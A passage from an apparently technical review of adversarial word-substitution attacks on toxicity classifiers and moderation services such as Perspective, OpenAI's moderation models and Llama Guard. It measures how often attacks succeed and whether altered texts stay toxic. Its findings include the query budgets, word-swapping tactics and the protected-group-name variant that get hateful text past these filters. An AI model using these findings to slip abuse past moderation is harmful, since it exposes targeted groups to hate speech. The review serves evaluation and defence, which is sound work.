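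Having more than one toxic class doesn't explain much either. An attack on the multilabel model has to leave all five toxic labels off, yet its success rate is only half a point lower than on the binary model trained on the same dataset. The tweet model differs in that it assigns each text a single class, so the benign class has to beat two toxic classes, and one of these may gain what the other loses. A binary model trained on the tweets would have shown whether that format matters there, but Bespalov and colleagues didn't include one.

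Class balance is a more promising explanation, though also untested. About 83% of the training tweets are toxic, compared with less than 5% of the Jigsaw training comments. Suppose an attack leaves a text with wording that is equally common in toxic and benign posts. A model that had learned these proportions accurately would give the text about an 83% chance of being toxic if it had trained on the tweets, and less than a 5% chance if it had trained on Jigsaw. An attacker can therefore get past the Jigsaw model just by removing the signs of abuse, but has to add signs of harmlessness to get past the tweet model, and replacing an insult with a synonym rarely adds any.

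Short texts may also be harder to attack. A tweet has few words to change, and if several are offensive, the attack may use up its permitted changes before disguising them all. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) provides indirect support from tasks other than toxicity. Most of its undefended models had their lowest accuracy under attack on a set of long film reviews, and the paper suggests that longer texts may be easier to attack. The same models withstood attacks better when sorting texts into several topics than when telling positive reviews from negative ones, but those tasks differ in much more than the number of classes.

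The two classifiers also started from different models. The tweet classifier was based on HateBERT, which may recognise more insults than DistilBERT because it was trained on posts from banned communities. If so, replacing one insult with another would hide less. This could explain why, when the attack had only five GloVe neighbours to choose from, its success rate was 34% on the tweets and 86% on the comments, but class balance would explain the gap equally well. Training HateBERT on the comments and DistilBERT on the tweets would separate the effect of the model from that of the data.

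### Attacks through a surrogate

Rusert and colleagues came closer to measuring what a poster could achieve, because their attack queries a surrogate classifier instead of the target. Their "accuracy" is the share of offensive tweets caught, so the figures they report are recall before the attack and recall under attack.

They used two sets of tweets. OLID's test set has 240 offensive tweets, which experienced annotators labelled. SOLID's has 3,002, and its creators built it semi-automatically, starting from OLID. The table shows results for the replacement vectors trained on deleted tweets, averaged over the surrogates. The last column for each dataset gives the loss divided by the recall before the attack, which is roughly comparable with a success rate.

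| Target | OLID: caught before and after | OLID: share of catches lost | SOLID: caught before and after | SOLID: share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (BERT) | 61%, 35% | 43% | 96%, 52% | 46% |
| vradivchev (BERT) | 69%, 32% | 54% | 93%, 39% | 58% |
| MIDAS (three networks that vote) | 66%, 37% | 44% | 99%, 56% | 43% |
| Perspective | 68%, 41% | 40% | 97%, 54% | 44% |
| Word list | 54%, 38% | 30% | 82%, 41% | 50% |

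On OLID, the losses ranged from 11 to 46 percentage points across all the combinations of surrogate, vectors and word-selection method that Rusert and colleagues tried. On SOLID, with the vectors in the table, the losses ranged from 33 to 69 points. Rusert and colleagues describe the SOLID losses as even greater, which is true in percentage points, but the classifiers also caught a larger share of the SOLID tweets before the attack. As a share of the tweets caught beforehand, the losses are nearly the same on both datasets for every target except the word list. The word list may differ because the attack presumably leaves a tweet unchanged if the surrogate already fails to flag it, and the surrogates may have missed many of the OLID tweets that the list caught.

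The word list is also a real example of a weak classifier that looks robust. It lost the fewest percentage points on both datasets, 16 and 41, but on SOLID it caught a smaller share of the tweets after the attack than any other target except vradivchev. The OLID comparisons are less certain because one percentage point is only 2.4 tweets, so chance could explain gaps of a few points.

NULI and vradivchev both use BERT, but vradivchev lost 11 points more on OLID when attacked. Rusert and colleagues suspect the cause is preprocessing, since vradivchev discards stopwords and so loses context, but they didn't test it with and without that step. They did run such a test on MIDAS, using a cruder attack that deletes all the spaces and adds the word "love". MIDAS's recall fell by 64 points, from 66% to 2%. Adding a step that splits run-together words reduced the loss to 33 points. A tester therefore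 has to attack the whole system, including any text cleaning.

The attack was weaker when it chose words by a separate network's attention instead of by deleting each word and checking the surrogate's score. NULI's average loss on OLID fell from 26 points to 17.

Recall fell to nearly zero when the surrogate and the target were the same classifier. Those attacks are the closest match to ToxicTrap's, and their results suggest that short texts alone don't protect a classifier. The results don't rule out an effect of length, because the attack had no stated cap on changed words. They also fit the class-balance explanation, since only a third of OLID's training tweets are offensive.

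All these targets date from 2019 or earlier, except Perspective, whose model Google could update. Newer detectors are still vulnerable. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated HateBench's attacks in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and found OpenAI's newer moderation model only slightly more robust than its predecessor.

### A "near-zero" accuracy that leaves out the failures

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, gave the attacker full access to the model. In each of ten rounds, their attack uses gradients to move the word vectors up to a fixed distance in the direction that increases the model's error, then substitutes real words whose vectors are close to the new ones. They ran it on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. They trained one version of each model on Jigsaw comments and another on ToxiGen, a set of statements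 about minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3.

Each run attacked 7,400 texts. On Jigsaw, the attack succeeded on 67.9% of texts against BERT and 32.6% against RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, the rates were 69.1% and 60.8%. But the paper also reports that the attacks brought every model to "near-complete failure", with accuracies between 0.06% and 0.21%. The two sets of figures can't describe the same texts, because an attack that succeeds on a third of them leaves the classifier's labels for the other two thirds unchanged.

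The accuracies are near zero because they cover only the successful attacks. For a later check, Furniturewala and Zubiaga split each set of adversarial examples in half, and the two halves add up to the number of successes. For BERT on Jigsaw, each half has 2,513 examples, which matches the 5,026 successes. By definition, the model gets such examples wrong. The 0.06% corresponds to three of the 5,026 texts that it somehow classified correctly when tested again.

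A tester can estimate the model's accuracy over all the texts after the attack by subtracting the success rate from the accuracy before the attack. This assumes that the attack counted a text as a success only if the model had first classified it correctly.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Success rate over all texts | Estimated accuracy under attack | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
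| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 67.9% | 27% | 0.06% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% | 32.6% | 62% | 0.21% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 69.1% | 13% | 0.20% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 60.8% | 25% | 0.09% |

The near-zero baseline is reasonable for the paper's main purpose of measuring how many successful attacks a defence can undo, but it doesn't support the claim that the classifiers are "entirely vulnerable".

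The Jigsaw rates also barely measure how well the attack hides abuse. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, so at least 4,443 of the 5,026 successes against BERT were harmless comments that the model came to flag. In one of the paper's examples, a complaint about the American immigration system is classified as toxic once "USA" becomes "us". The true number of false alarms is probably higher, because BERT missed many of the toxic comments to begin with. Its accuracy was 78.35% on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and benign comments and about 95% on the natural mix, which together imply that it caught roughly 59% of the toxic ones. That would leave about 340 toxic comments for the attack to disguise, and even if it disguised them all, they would make up only 7% of the successes. The 67.9% success rate mostly measures how easily the attack can provoke false alarms, and it can't be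 compared with ToxicTrap's 99.27%. ToxiGen's texts were about half toxic, so its rates mix false alarms and missed abuse more evenly.

RoBERTa's much lower rate on Jigsaw suggests that the starting model matters, since both models learned from the same data. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call this an architecture effect, but warn that their attack took its replacement words from a BERT model, which may have made RoBERTa look stronger than it is. The choice of replacement words can't fully explain the lower rate, because the same attack succeeded on 60.8% of the ToxiGen texts against RoBERTa.

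### What a report has to state

A report of a success rate should define the denominator by stating how many texts the tester started with, how many were toxic, and whether the attack skipped texts the classifier already got wrong. It should also give recall before and after the attack, the share of benign texts flagged, and the threshold for each label.

The query budget can matter as much as the method. *LBA* tested TextFooler against BERT on film reviews that averaged 20 words. TextFooler succeeded 14% of the time with 50 queries per review, 52% with 100, and 73% with 150. ToxicTrap averaged 48 queries per tweet, so a service that cut users off after 50 would presumably stop some of its attacks.

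Testers need to report the attacker's access together with the limits on changing the text, because an attacker with less access can compensate by changing more words. In the same test, TextFooler could see the classifier's scores, while five other attacks saw only its labels. With 50 queries, the label-only attacks succeeded 91% of the time, far more often than TextFooler. They swap words at random until the label changes, then try to repair the text. Their finished examples had between 14% and 31% of the words changed on average, compared with 11% for TextFooler's. Without those figures, seeing less of the classifier would appear to help the attacker.

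The stated limits should include the minimum number of changes that the program always allows. A tester who repeated ToxicTrap's tweet experiment with a strict 10% cap would probably get a success rate below 72% and could wrongly conclude that the classifier was stronger.

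## Checking that the altered text is still toxic

The easiest way to make a toxicity classifier label a text benign is to remove the abuse. When an attack does this, the classifier's label is correct, but the attack still counts as a success because the goal function checks only the classifier's output. Success rates like ToxicTrap's therefore include both toxic texts that the classifier mislabeled and texts that the attack made benign.

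Zhu and colleagues give replacing "imbecile" with "knucklehead" as an example of a valid attack. The new sentence contains a small grammatical error ("an knucklehead"), but it is still clearly an insult. Replacing "incompetent idiots" with "capable geeks" is invalid because it turns a complaint about Seattle's politicians into something close to praise. In another invalid example, a comment called Facebook a platform for "sophomoric idiots" to post examples of their "stupidity", and the attack changed "idiots" to "organisations" and "stupidity" to "achievements".

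### Why the automatic checks miss this

Both replacements in the Seattle comment have the right part of speech. The comment can also pass a sentence-similarity check because seven of its nine words are unchanged and it is still about who runs Seattle.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether a sentence encoder can tell good word replacements from bad ones. They took news stories that TextFooler had attacked and replaced up to ten of the attacked words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. They compared each result with the original, using the same encoder as ToxicTrap. On average, antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the average cosine similarity above roughly 0.80, not far below ToxicTrap's minimum of about 0.88. The scores for good and bad replacements overlapped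 so much that no threshold could separate them. Chiang and Lee attribute this to most encoders not learning to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

ToxicTrap doesn't require a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one. Such a requirement might have blocked the "capable" substitution. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, counter-fitted word vectors scored 0.98 at telling synonyms from antonyms. But they scored only 0.63 at telling synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in a wrong one, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Of the 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in one set of news stories, 75% were synonyms in another sense and 20% were synonyms in the right sense.

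Chiang and Lee used WordNet to decide what counts as a synonym. For toxicity, this standard is too strict in some cases, since one insult can replace another without being its dictionary synonym, and too lenient in others, since a correct synonym may be much milder.

### TaeBench's filter

Zhu and colleagues' solution was to filter the texts after the attacks. Their 25 recipes produced 936,742 raw examples, which went through four steps:

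1. Remove exact duplicates, since different recipes often arrive at the same text.
2. Remove texts with poor grammar, using the open-source checker LanguageTool.
3. Remove unnatural texts, using a BERT model trained on 2,370 altered texts that people had rated. "Natural" meant that a person could plausibly have written the text, including in "internet language".
4. Keep a text only if two models both call it toxic. One is Mistral 7B, a small general language model that received five worked examples in its prompt. The other is a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, trained further on about 2,600 altered texts with human labels.

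To check the filter, they drew 200 texts at random at each stage. Three people judged toxicity and three judged naturalness, and a fourth settled disagreements.

| Stage | Texts left | Removed | Toxic, by human rating | Natural, by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 461,494 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| After the grammar check | 425,048 | 50,200 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
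| After the naturalness model | 401,782 | 23,266 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| After the two toxicity models | 264,672 | 137,110 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

The first three steps made no real difference to toxicity, as expected, since none of them tests for it. The whole filter raised the toxic share by 5.6 points. The samples of 200 are small, so the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about zero to 11 points, and the 6.4-point gain in naturalness could be chance.

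About 6% of the final dataset, or some 15,000 texts, is still not toxic by these ratings. A classifier that agreed with the human raters on every text would therefore appear to miss 6% of TaeBench.

The grammar check can miss most errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors per text. The check may also discard valid examples, because many abusive posts are ungrammatical before the attack.

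The naturalness model removed 32% of the altered tweets that reached it but only about 2% of the altered Jigsaw comments. ToxicTrap changes a larger share of the words in tweets, so the altered tweets may have been less natural. The model may also have misclassified ordinary Twitter language as unnatural, and Zhu and colleagues don't give separate human ratings that would settle the question.

An insult doesn't have to sound natural to be insulting. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, make a similar point that people who download illegally shared PDFs know the file has been altered to get past a filter and don't mind as long as they can read it. Zhu and colleagues do require naturalness, but their reason is that a language model can easily detect unnatural text.

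### Correcting the success rate

A tester can correct a success rate with one multiplication:

valid success rate = success rate × share of successful texts that are still toxic.

ToxicTrap's recommended recipe succeeded on 98.75% of the texts it attacked on the multilabel model. If 88.5% of those altered texts were still toxic, the success rate counting only texts that stayed toxic would be about 87%.

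This is only an illustration, because the 88.5% is an average over 25 recipes and three victim models. Some recipes, such as DeepWordBug, only misspell words, which rarely removes an insult, so texts altered by recipes that only substitute words may stay toxic less often than the average. But Zhu and colleagues give no ratings for the unaltered seed texts, and their raters might not have agreed with all the original labels. If the raters had called only 95% of the seeds toxic, the attacks would have removed the toxicity from about 7% of the toxic seeds, not 11.5%.

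The correction can also underestimate what a better attack would achieve. If "moron" and "child" are both candidates to replace a slur, and both get past the classifier, a greedy search keeps "child" if it scores higher. A check at the end would then reject the text, even though "moron" was a valid alternative. A tester can avoid this by making the validity check one of the search's constraints. To save time, the program can run the check only on candidates that have already got past the classifier.

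### Toxicity models as judges of toxicity

TaeBench's last step is partly circular. The attacks produce texts that one toxicity model fails to flag as toxic, and the filter keeps only those that two other models do flag. Zhu and colleagues expect their examples to transfer between classifiers because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. By the same reasoning, the filter should tend to discard the examples that best fool the first model. Training the RoBERTa classifier on human-labelled altered texts reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

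The human ratings give a rough estimate of how many toxic texts the last step removes. Before it, 87.97% of 401,782 texts were toxic, or about 353,000. Afterwards, 94.17% of 264,672 were, or about 249,000. The step therefore removed about 104,000 toxic texts along with 33,000 that weren't toxic, so roughly three quarters of the texts it rejected were still toxic. The samples are small, so the true share could be from about 60% to 90%, but even 60% would be a large loss.

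Mistral probably accounts for most of the rejections. The RoBERTa classifier recognised 93% of the toxic texts in a held-out test, so on its own it should have rejected only about 7%, whereas the two models together rejected about 29%. Mistral's best prompt was 76% accurate, but always answering "toxic" would have been 88% accurate if the test texts had the same mix of toxic and non-toxic texts as the raw examples.

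The same comparison makes the RoBERTa classifier's F1 score of 94% less impressive, because always answering "toxic" would also give an F1 of about 94% on that mix. Its AUC of 82% is more informative. It means the classifier would score a random toxic text higher than a random non-toxic one about 82% of the time.

Mistral and the human raters also used different criteria. Mistral was prompted to judge whether the passage contains "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The human raters' definition covers threats, graphic violence, sexually explicit material and propaganda as well. A politely worded threat is toxic by the raters' definition, but Mistral could reasonably answer no.

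Zhu and colleagues also ran the filter on altered benign texts, keeping only those that came out as benign. The last step cut these from 40,386 to 4,193, a 90% reduction. Most of the attacks may have introduced real abuse. But the search had selected these texts because one toxicity model classified them as toxic, so two more models could easily have misclassified harmless ones too. The paper has no human ratings for this set, so either explanation is possible.

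A tester who builds a similar filter should have people rate a sample of the rejected texts as well as the accepted ones. It may also help to show the judge the seed text and ask whether its abuse has survived. The judge would then have a different task from the victim model and information that the victim model lacks.

### How readers rate word substitutions

Human studies of word substitution have mostly used film reviews, restaurant reviews and news. Their results for TextFooler vary greatly, largely because their questions differed.

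For *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, people judged whether the altered text was similar to the original, dissimilar or somewhere in between. Morris and colleagues thought that asking about similarity made the attack look better than it was, because two texts that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, highlighted the changes, and asked ten people whether they preserved the original meaning.

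In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked workers about one replaced word at a time, shown with a few words on either side. In a first trial, many workers agreed that "bad" could replace "good", so the researchers added an example and stressed that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the same context.

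The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had 378 participants and covered nine attacks. Participants read a mix of altered and unaltered reviews of up to 50 words and judged, among other things, whether each was positive or negative.

| Study | What raters judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) | Average of 0.91 on film reviews and 0.86 on sentence pairs |
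| Morris and colleagues | Changes preserve the meaning, from 1 to 5 | Average of 3.28, where 4 is "agree" |
| Hauser and colleagues | One change preserves the meaning, from 1 to 7 | 24% of changes above 5, "somewhat agree" |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Positive or negative | 85.9% correct, compared with 88.8% for unaltered texts of all kinds |

Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, and about 1% for BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT. They assumed that every replacement in a text must preserve the meaning and that the replacements are independent, so a text with many changes is almost never valid. For example, if 24% of replacements are acceptable, the chance that two are both acceptable is under 6%, and for three it is about 1.4%.

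This is a reasonable test of whether an attack preserves meaning, but not of whether the classifier made a mistake. TextFooler turned one film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which changes both the meaning and the reviewer's verdict. If it had only changed "ride" to "motorbike", the sentence would be nonsense but still praise. Similarly, a comment can remain abusive after an attack has garbled everything except the insult. Dyrmishi and colleagues' question about the label is the best suited to measuring a toxicity classifier's errors.

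Attacks differ widely in how often people still give the altered text its original label. Participants did so for 72% of the altered texts overall and 75% of those from PWWS. The figure was only 55% each for BAE and CLARE, another attack that uses a masked language model, which is little better than guessing between two labels. These low scores fit ToxicTrap's published examples, in which the masked model replaced slurs with "wolf" and "child". ToxicTrap therefore seems right to use GloVe neighbours instead of the masked model.

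The raw TaeBench texts did better than these reviews, with 88.5% still toxic. This may be partly because some of the recipes use misspellings. It may also be because a toxic comment often contains several signs of abuse, and under a broad definition of toxicity it is still toxic if only one of them survives.

### Success under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues looked for limits at which people would agree, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning. They raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the whole texts as measured by a different encoder, and added a grammar check. People's average rating of how well the meaning was preserved rose to about 4. The attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

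The word-similarity limit caused most of the drop in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two constraints, success rates on the three sets of reviews rose from between 5% and 14% to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the grammar check changed these rates by about one percentage point.

TextFooler compares each new text with the previous version instead of the seed text. When Hauser and colleagues compared with the seed text at the same similarity threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news stories and from 90% to 49% on reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for texts cut it further, to 8% on news stories and 11% on reviews. ToxicTrap's experiments may also have compared each text with the previous version, so anyone repeating them should compare with the seed text.

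Some of the successes lost in these drops may have been valid. Hauser and colleagues point out that Morris's thresholds also reject many replacements that people accept. The valid success rate for these attacks probably lies between the strict and lenient figures, and only human ratings can narrow the range. Nobody appears to have published a test of ToxicTrap under limits set this way.

Attacking a classifier that is harder to fool may also produce worse texts. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures, but human raters judged that only 7% of a sample of its texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all the rated texts came from attacks on a classifier hardened by adversarial training. The hardening may not have been the cause,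 because the paper attributes the problem to replacements from a masked language model and the deletion of words. Even so, the share of valid texts measured on one classifier may not apply to another.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are expensive and reading abuse is unpleasant, so researchers increasingly use large language models instead. *LBA* asked GPT-4o to classify altered film reviews and counted how often it gave the original label. The label-only attacks had succeeded 91% of the time with 50 queries, but GPT-4o gave the original label to only 61% to 66% of their texts, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. Multiplying those shares by the success rate gives a valid success rate of 55% to 60%. Much of the apparent success therefore came from changing the review's opinion.

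Ten human volunteers gave similar results, with 63% to 70% correct on short reviews. They rated texts from attacks with a larger query budget, so the comparison is only approximate. Similar averages also don't show that GPT-4o and the volunteers agreed about which texts were valid.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's judgments with those of two human annotators, text by text, on 150 examples. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged whether an altered text still meant the same as the original. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and one annotator, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two annotators, so the model agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. The same people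 reached 0.79 when judging whether an answer contained a hallucination, which suggests that equivalence of meaning is hard to judge even for careful readers.

Some uses of a model judge can't produce a valid success rate. *Q-FAKER* (2025) shows GPT-4o-mini two altered versions of a text and asks which better preserves the meaning. This ranks the attacks, but even the preferred version may be invalid.

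None of these three papers tested a judge on toxicity. A current model would probably do better than Mistral 7B, but it could still make the same mistakes as the moderation system under test, particularly if both come from the same company. Before relying on a judge, the tester should measure how well it agrees with people on altered toxic texts.

### Milder, dated and disputed insults

Testers would need a rule for borderline texts even if their judges made no mistakes. ToxicTrap replaced a vulgar adjective describing a concert tour with "lousy", which removed the vulgarity but kept the complaint. If the platform bans obscenity, the classifier is right to let the new version through. If it bans contempt instead, neither version may have been a violation, since the target is a concert tour. For a multilabel classifier, the tester can ask raters about each label separately and require only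 that at least one label the platform acts on still applies.

TaeBench's guidelines for human annotators define toxicity broadly enough to include a request for advice about sex, even when it isn't explicit. Moderators of a sex education site wouldn't count such a request as toxic, so they would judge a different share of the same texts valid.

These attacks predictably produce dated insults, because a search for words that a classifier doesn't recognise will find words that few people use. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced in news stories had appeared a median of 736 times in the classifier's training data, while the replacements had appeared 18 times. One of the five examples in Mistral's prompt is "Jesus walks blackguard", with "yes" as the correct answer. Dictionaries list "blackguard" as an insult, but some readers won't know the word and may not find it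 very insulting even after looking it up. Raters should judge such words as the platform's users would read them, without a dictionary.

Disputed texts are harder to handle, and TaeBench's procedure mostly hides them. The fourth person's decision turns a split vote into a yes or no. Zhu and colleagues also dropped the "unsure" cases from the data used to train and test their two fine-tuned models, so those models' scores cover only texts that people found reasonably clear. Judges can disagree considerably, as when Morris and colleagues had ten of them choose among five answers about meaning and the most popular answer got only five votes on average.

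Recording how many raters call each text toxic before and after the attack would be more informative. In ToxicTrap's "village idiot" example, Bespalov and colleagues list a "ground truth" toxicity of 90.32% for the seed, presumably the share of crowd workers who found it toxic, but give no figure for the altered version. If a classifier's score is meant to estimate the share of readers who would object, a drop from 0.90 to 0.55 is correct when only 55% of readers still object. If nine of ten raters call the seed toxic and six call the altered version toxic, the attack would count as valid under a majority rule but not under a rule that requires eight.

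## Testing moderation systems in use

A tester can attack a moderation service by running the whole search against it, with a query every time the search needs a score, or by sending it stored examples from earlier attacks on other models. *HateBench* used TextFooler on Perspective and needed an average of 329 queries per text, or about 39,000 for 120 texts. Zhu and colleagues set aside 38,539 altered Jigsaw comments for testing, and each needs one query. The two tests can therefore take about the same number of queries, but only the first measures how well the service resists a search aimed directly at it.

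Testers can query a moderation service repeatedly to learn whether someone who can see its scores could find a rewording that gets through. They can also run stored examples from attacks on other models to see whether the service shares those models' weaknesses. A service can pass the test with stored examples and still fail under repeated querying if its mistakes differ from those of the other models.

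### Repeated queries to three detectors

*HateBench*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, used hateful texts written by language models rather than people. Its researchers labelled 3,641 such texts about 34 identity groups. They attacked Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an open-source classifier based on RoBERTa, using a sample of 120 texts that all three flagged. They used each detector's scores but had no access to its workings.

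Becker and colleagues repeated the attacks in 2026 on the same 120 texts, on another 120 from the same dataset, and on 120 they generated themselves. By then OpenAI had withdrawn the model the first study attacked, so they used its successor. The table shows success rates for the two attacks that only replace whole words, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Detector and attack | First study | Same texts, repeated | New sample | Newly generated texts |
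|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, TextFooler | 96.6% (329) | 96.6% (322) | 88.3% (307) | 91.7% (429) |
| Perspective, PWWS | 93.3% (504) | 93.3% (511) | 84.2% (452) | 81.7% (598) |
| OpenAI, TextFooler | 97.4% (222), older model | 99.1% (310), newer model | 91.7% (218), newer model | 96.5% (296), newer model |
| OpenAI, PWWS | 90.3% (456), older model | 86.0% (502), newer model | 85.0% (446), newer model | 87.6% (572), newer model |
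| TweetHate, TextFooler | 97.5% (207) | 97.5% (207) | 99.1% (207) | 97.5% (289) |
| TweetHate, PWWS | 88.3% (457) | 88.3% (456) | 84.7% (421) | 88.2% (547) |

Every rate is at least 80%. TweetHate is a fixed model, so its identical rates in the first two columns show that the second team ran these attacks the same way as the first. Perspective's rates also match, which suggests that Google hadn't made it harder to fool in the meantime.

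Most rates were lower on the new sample, perhaps because of chance or a different mix of texts. With 120 texts, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Becker and colleagues suspect that the original sample was too easy. They found that the first study used a threshold of 0.055 on OpenAI's score to pick its texts but 0.37 to judge the attacks, so six of the 120 texts counted as harmless before any attack. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the drop, because the attack program seems to have skipped those six texts; the published rates for OpenAI's older model fit a total of about 114. Perspective's rates also fell, although the first study used the same threshold, 0.356, for both steps.

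A text counted as getting through if its hate score fell below 0.356 on Perspective, 0.37 on OpenAI's service or 0.5 on TweetHate. The experiments tracked only that score, so some of these texts might still have triggered another category, such as harassment.

The results also do not transfer directly to ordinary posts. The texts in the dataset average 66 words, much longer than a tweet, which partly explains why the attacks needed several times as many queries as ToxicTrap did. The detectors also perform better on these model-written texts than on human writing. Perspective's F1 score was 0.821 on the dataset and 0.679 on a set of comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

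The number of queries an attack needs gives services some protection. On a free account limited to one request per second, Becker and colleagues needed more than five minutes per text to attack Perspective with TextFooler. *HateBench* recommends that services watch for long runs of nearly identical queries, which ordinary users have no reason to send.

### A stricter attack that works better

Three of the *HateBench* researchers checked whether the altered texts were still as hateful as the originals, using a sample of 30 for each combination of attack and detector. For TextFooler, 73% of the texts they judged were still as hateful when the attack targeted Perspective, 93% when it targeted OpenAI's older model and 86% when it targeted TweetHate. Multiplying these percentages by the attack's success rates gives valid success rates of about 71%, 90% and 84%. The same calculation for PWWS gives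 67%, 75% and 68%.

Most of the invalid texts no longer named the group that the original text targeted. The researchers found that many of the words with the most influence on the detectors' scores were names of identity groups, along with words such as "inferior" and "burden". An attack that looks for influential words will therefore often replace the group's name, and a text that no longer refers to the group may no longer be hate speech.

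The researchers then reran TextFooler without letting it change these names. Its success rate fell, but nearly all of its texts were now valid.

| Detector | TextFooler: success | Still as hateful | Valid success | Names protected: success | Still as hateful | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% |
| OpenAI, older model | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% | 95.5% | 96.2% | 92% |
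| TweetHate | 97.5% | 85.7% | 84% | 95.2% | 100.0% | 95% |

The stricter attack is stronger by the measure that matters, although it looks weaker by the usual one. The unrestricted search had been stopping at easy replacements that ruined the text when harder, valid ones were available. With so few rated texts, only the larger differences mean much, but the results point in the same direction for all three detectors.

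The paraphrase attack needed fewer than 20 queries on average and succeeded 82% to 94% of the time, but the raters judged fewer than half of its texts to be as hateful as the originals. Its valid success rate was 29% to 42%, far below that of word substitution.

### OpenAI's older and newer models

The repeat study allows a direct comparison of OpenAI's two moderation models, text-moderation and omni-moderation, on the same original texts.

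| Attack | Older model | Newer model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% | −1.7 |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% | −6.1 |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% | −4.3 |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% | +1.7 |
| TextFooler, names protected | 95.5% | 82.5% | −13.0 |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% | −1.9 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that robustness has "improved slightly", by about five points. That figure averages the sizes of the changes in attack success rate and ignores their direction, so it counts TextFooler's rise as an improvement. When direction is included, success rates fell by an average of 4.2 points, and about half of that comes from the attack with protected names. The average fall for the other five attacks was 2.5 points, or about three texts out of 114.

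Some of the 13-point fall on OpenAI's service could be due to a difference in the texts tested. The first study's rates for the restricted attack don't fit the number of texts behind its other results, so the researchers may have run it on a different set. On TweetHate, for example, the other attacks' rates all fit 120 texts, but the restricted attack's 95.2% does not, since 114 successes would be 95.0% and 115 would be 95.8%. When the second team repeated the restricted attack on TweetHate, which hadn't changed, the rate dropped to 91.7%, while those of ordinary TextFooler and PWWS stayed the same.

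The effort the attack needed also suggests a small improvement. On the shared texts, TextFooler needed 310 queries per text against the newer model and 222 against the older one, and it changed 13.9% of the words instead of 11.0%. But on the new sample it needed only 218 queries against the newer model, so the choice of texts affects the effort as much as the choice of model does. Both comparisons also use a threshold of 0.37 for both models, although a score of 0.37 may not mean the same thing in each.

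Becker and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's near-perfect rate on the newer model comes from replacing group names, in which case the model may be right not to flag some of the results. They judged only seven of ten such texts to be as hateful as the originals, but ten texts are too few to settle the point. The attack that leaves group names unchanged is a better guide, and it succeeded against the newer model on 82% to 88% of texts across the three samples. Despite any improvement OpenAI made between the two models, someone who can query the newer one a few hundred times per text will usually get a hateful text past it.

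### What TaeBench's miss rates include

Zhu and colleagues used stored examples. They attacked three local classifiers, filtered the results for quality and sent the test portion of the resulting dataset, TaeBench, to four moderation systems:

- Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data
- OpenAI's older moderation model
- Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that labels text safe or unsafe, in its first version
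- NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for adding checks to a chatbot, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the underlying model

They report the share of altered toxic texts that each system failed to flag, which they call the attack success rate. A separate table gives the miss rates of three of the systems on the unaltered toxic texts.

| System | Jigsaw, unaltered: missed | Jigsaw, altered: missed | Tweets, unaltered: missed | Tweets, altered: missed |
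|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 43.83% | 77.22% | 26.78% | 67.37% |
| Detoxify | 9.14% | 36.20% | 17.84% | 36.13% |
| OpenAI, older model | 24.10% | 21.68% | 24.86% | 36.41% |
| NeMo Guardrails | Not reported | 8.94% | Not reported | 7.31% |

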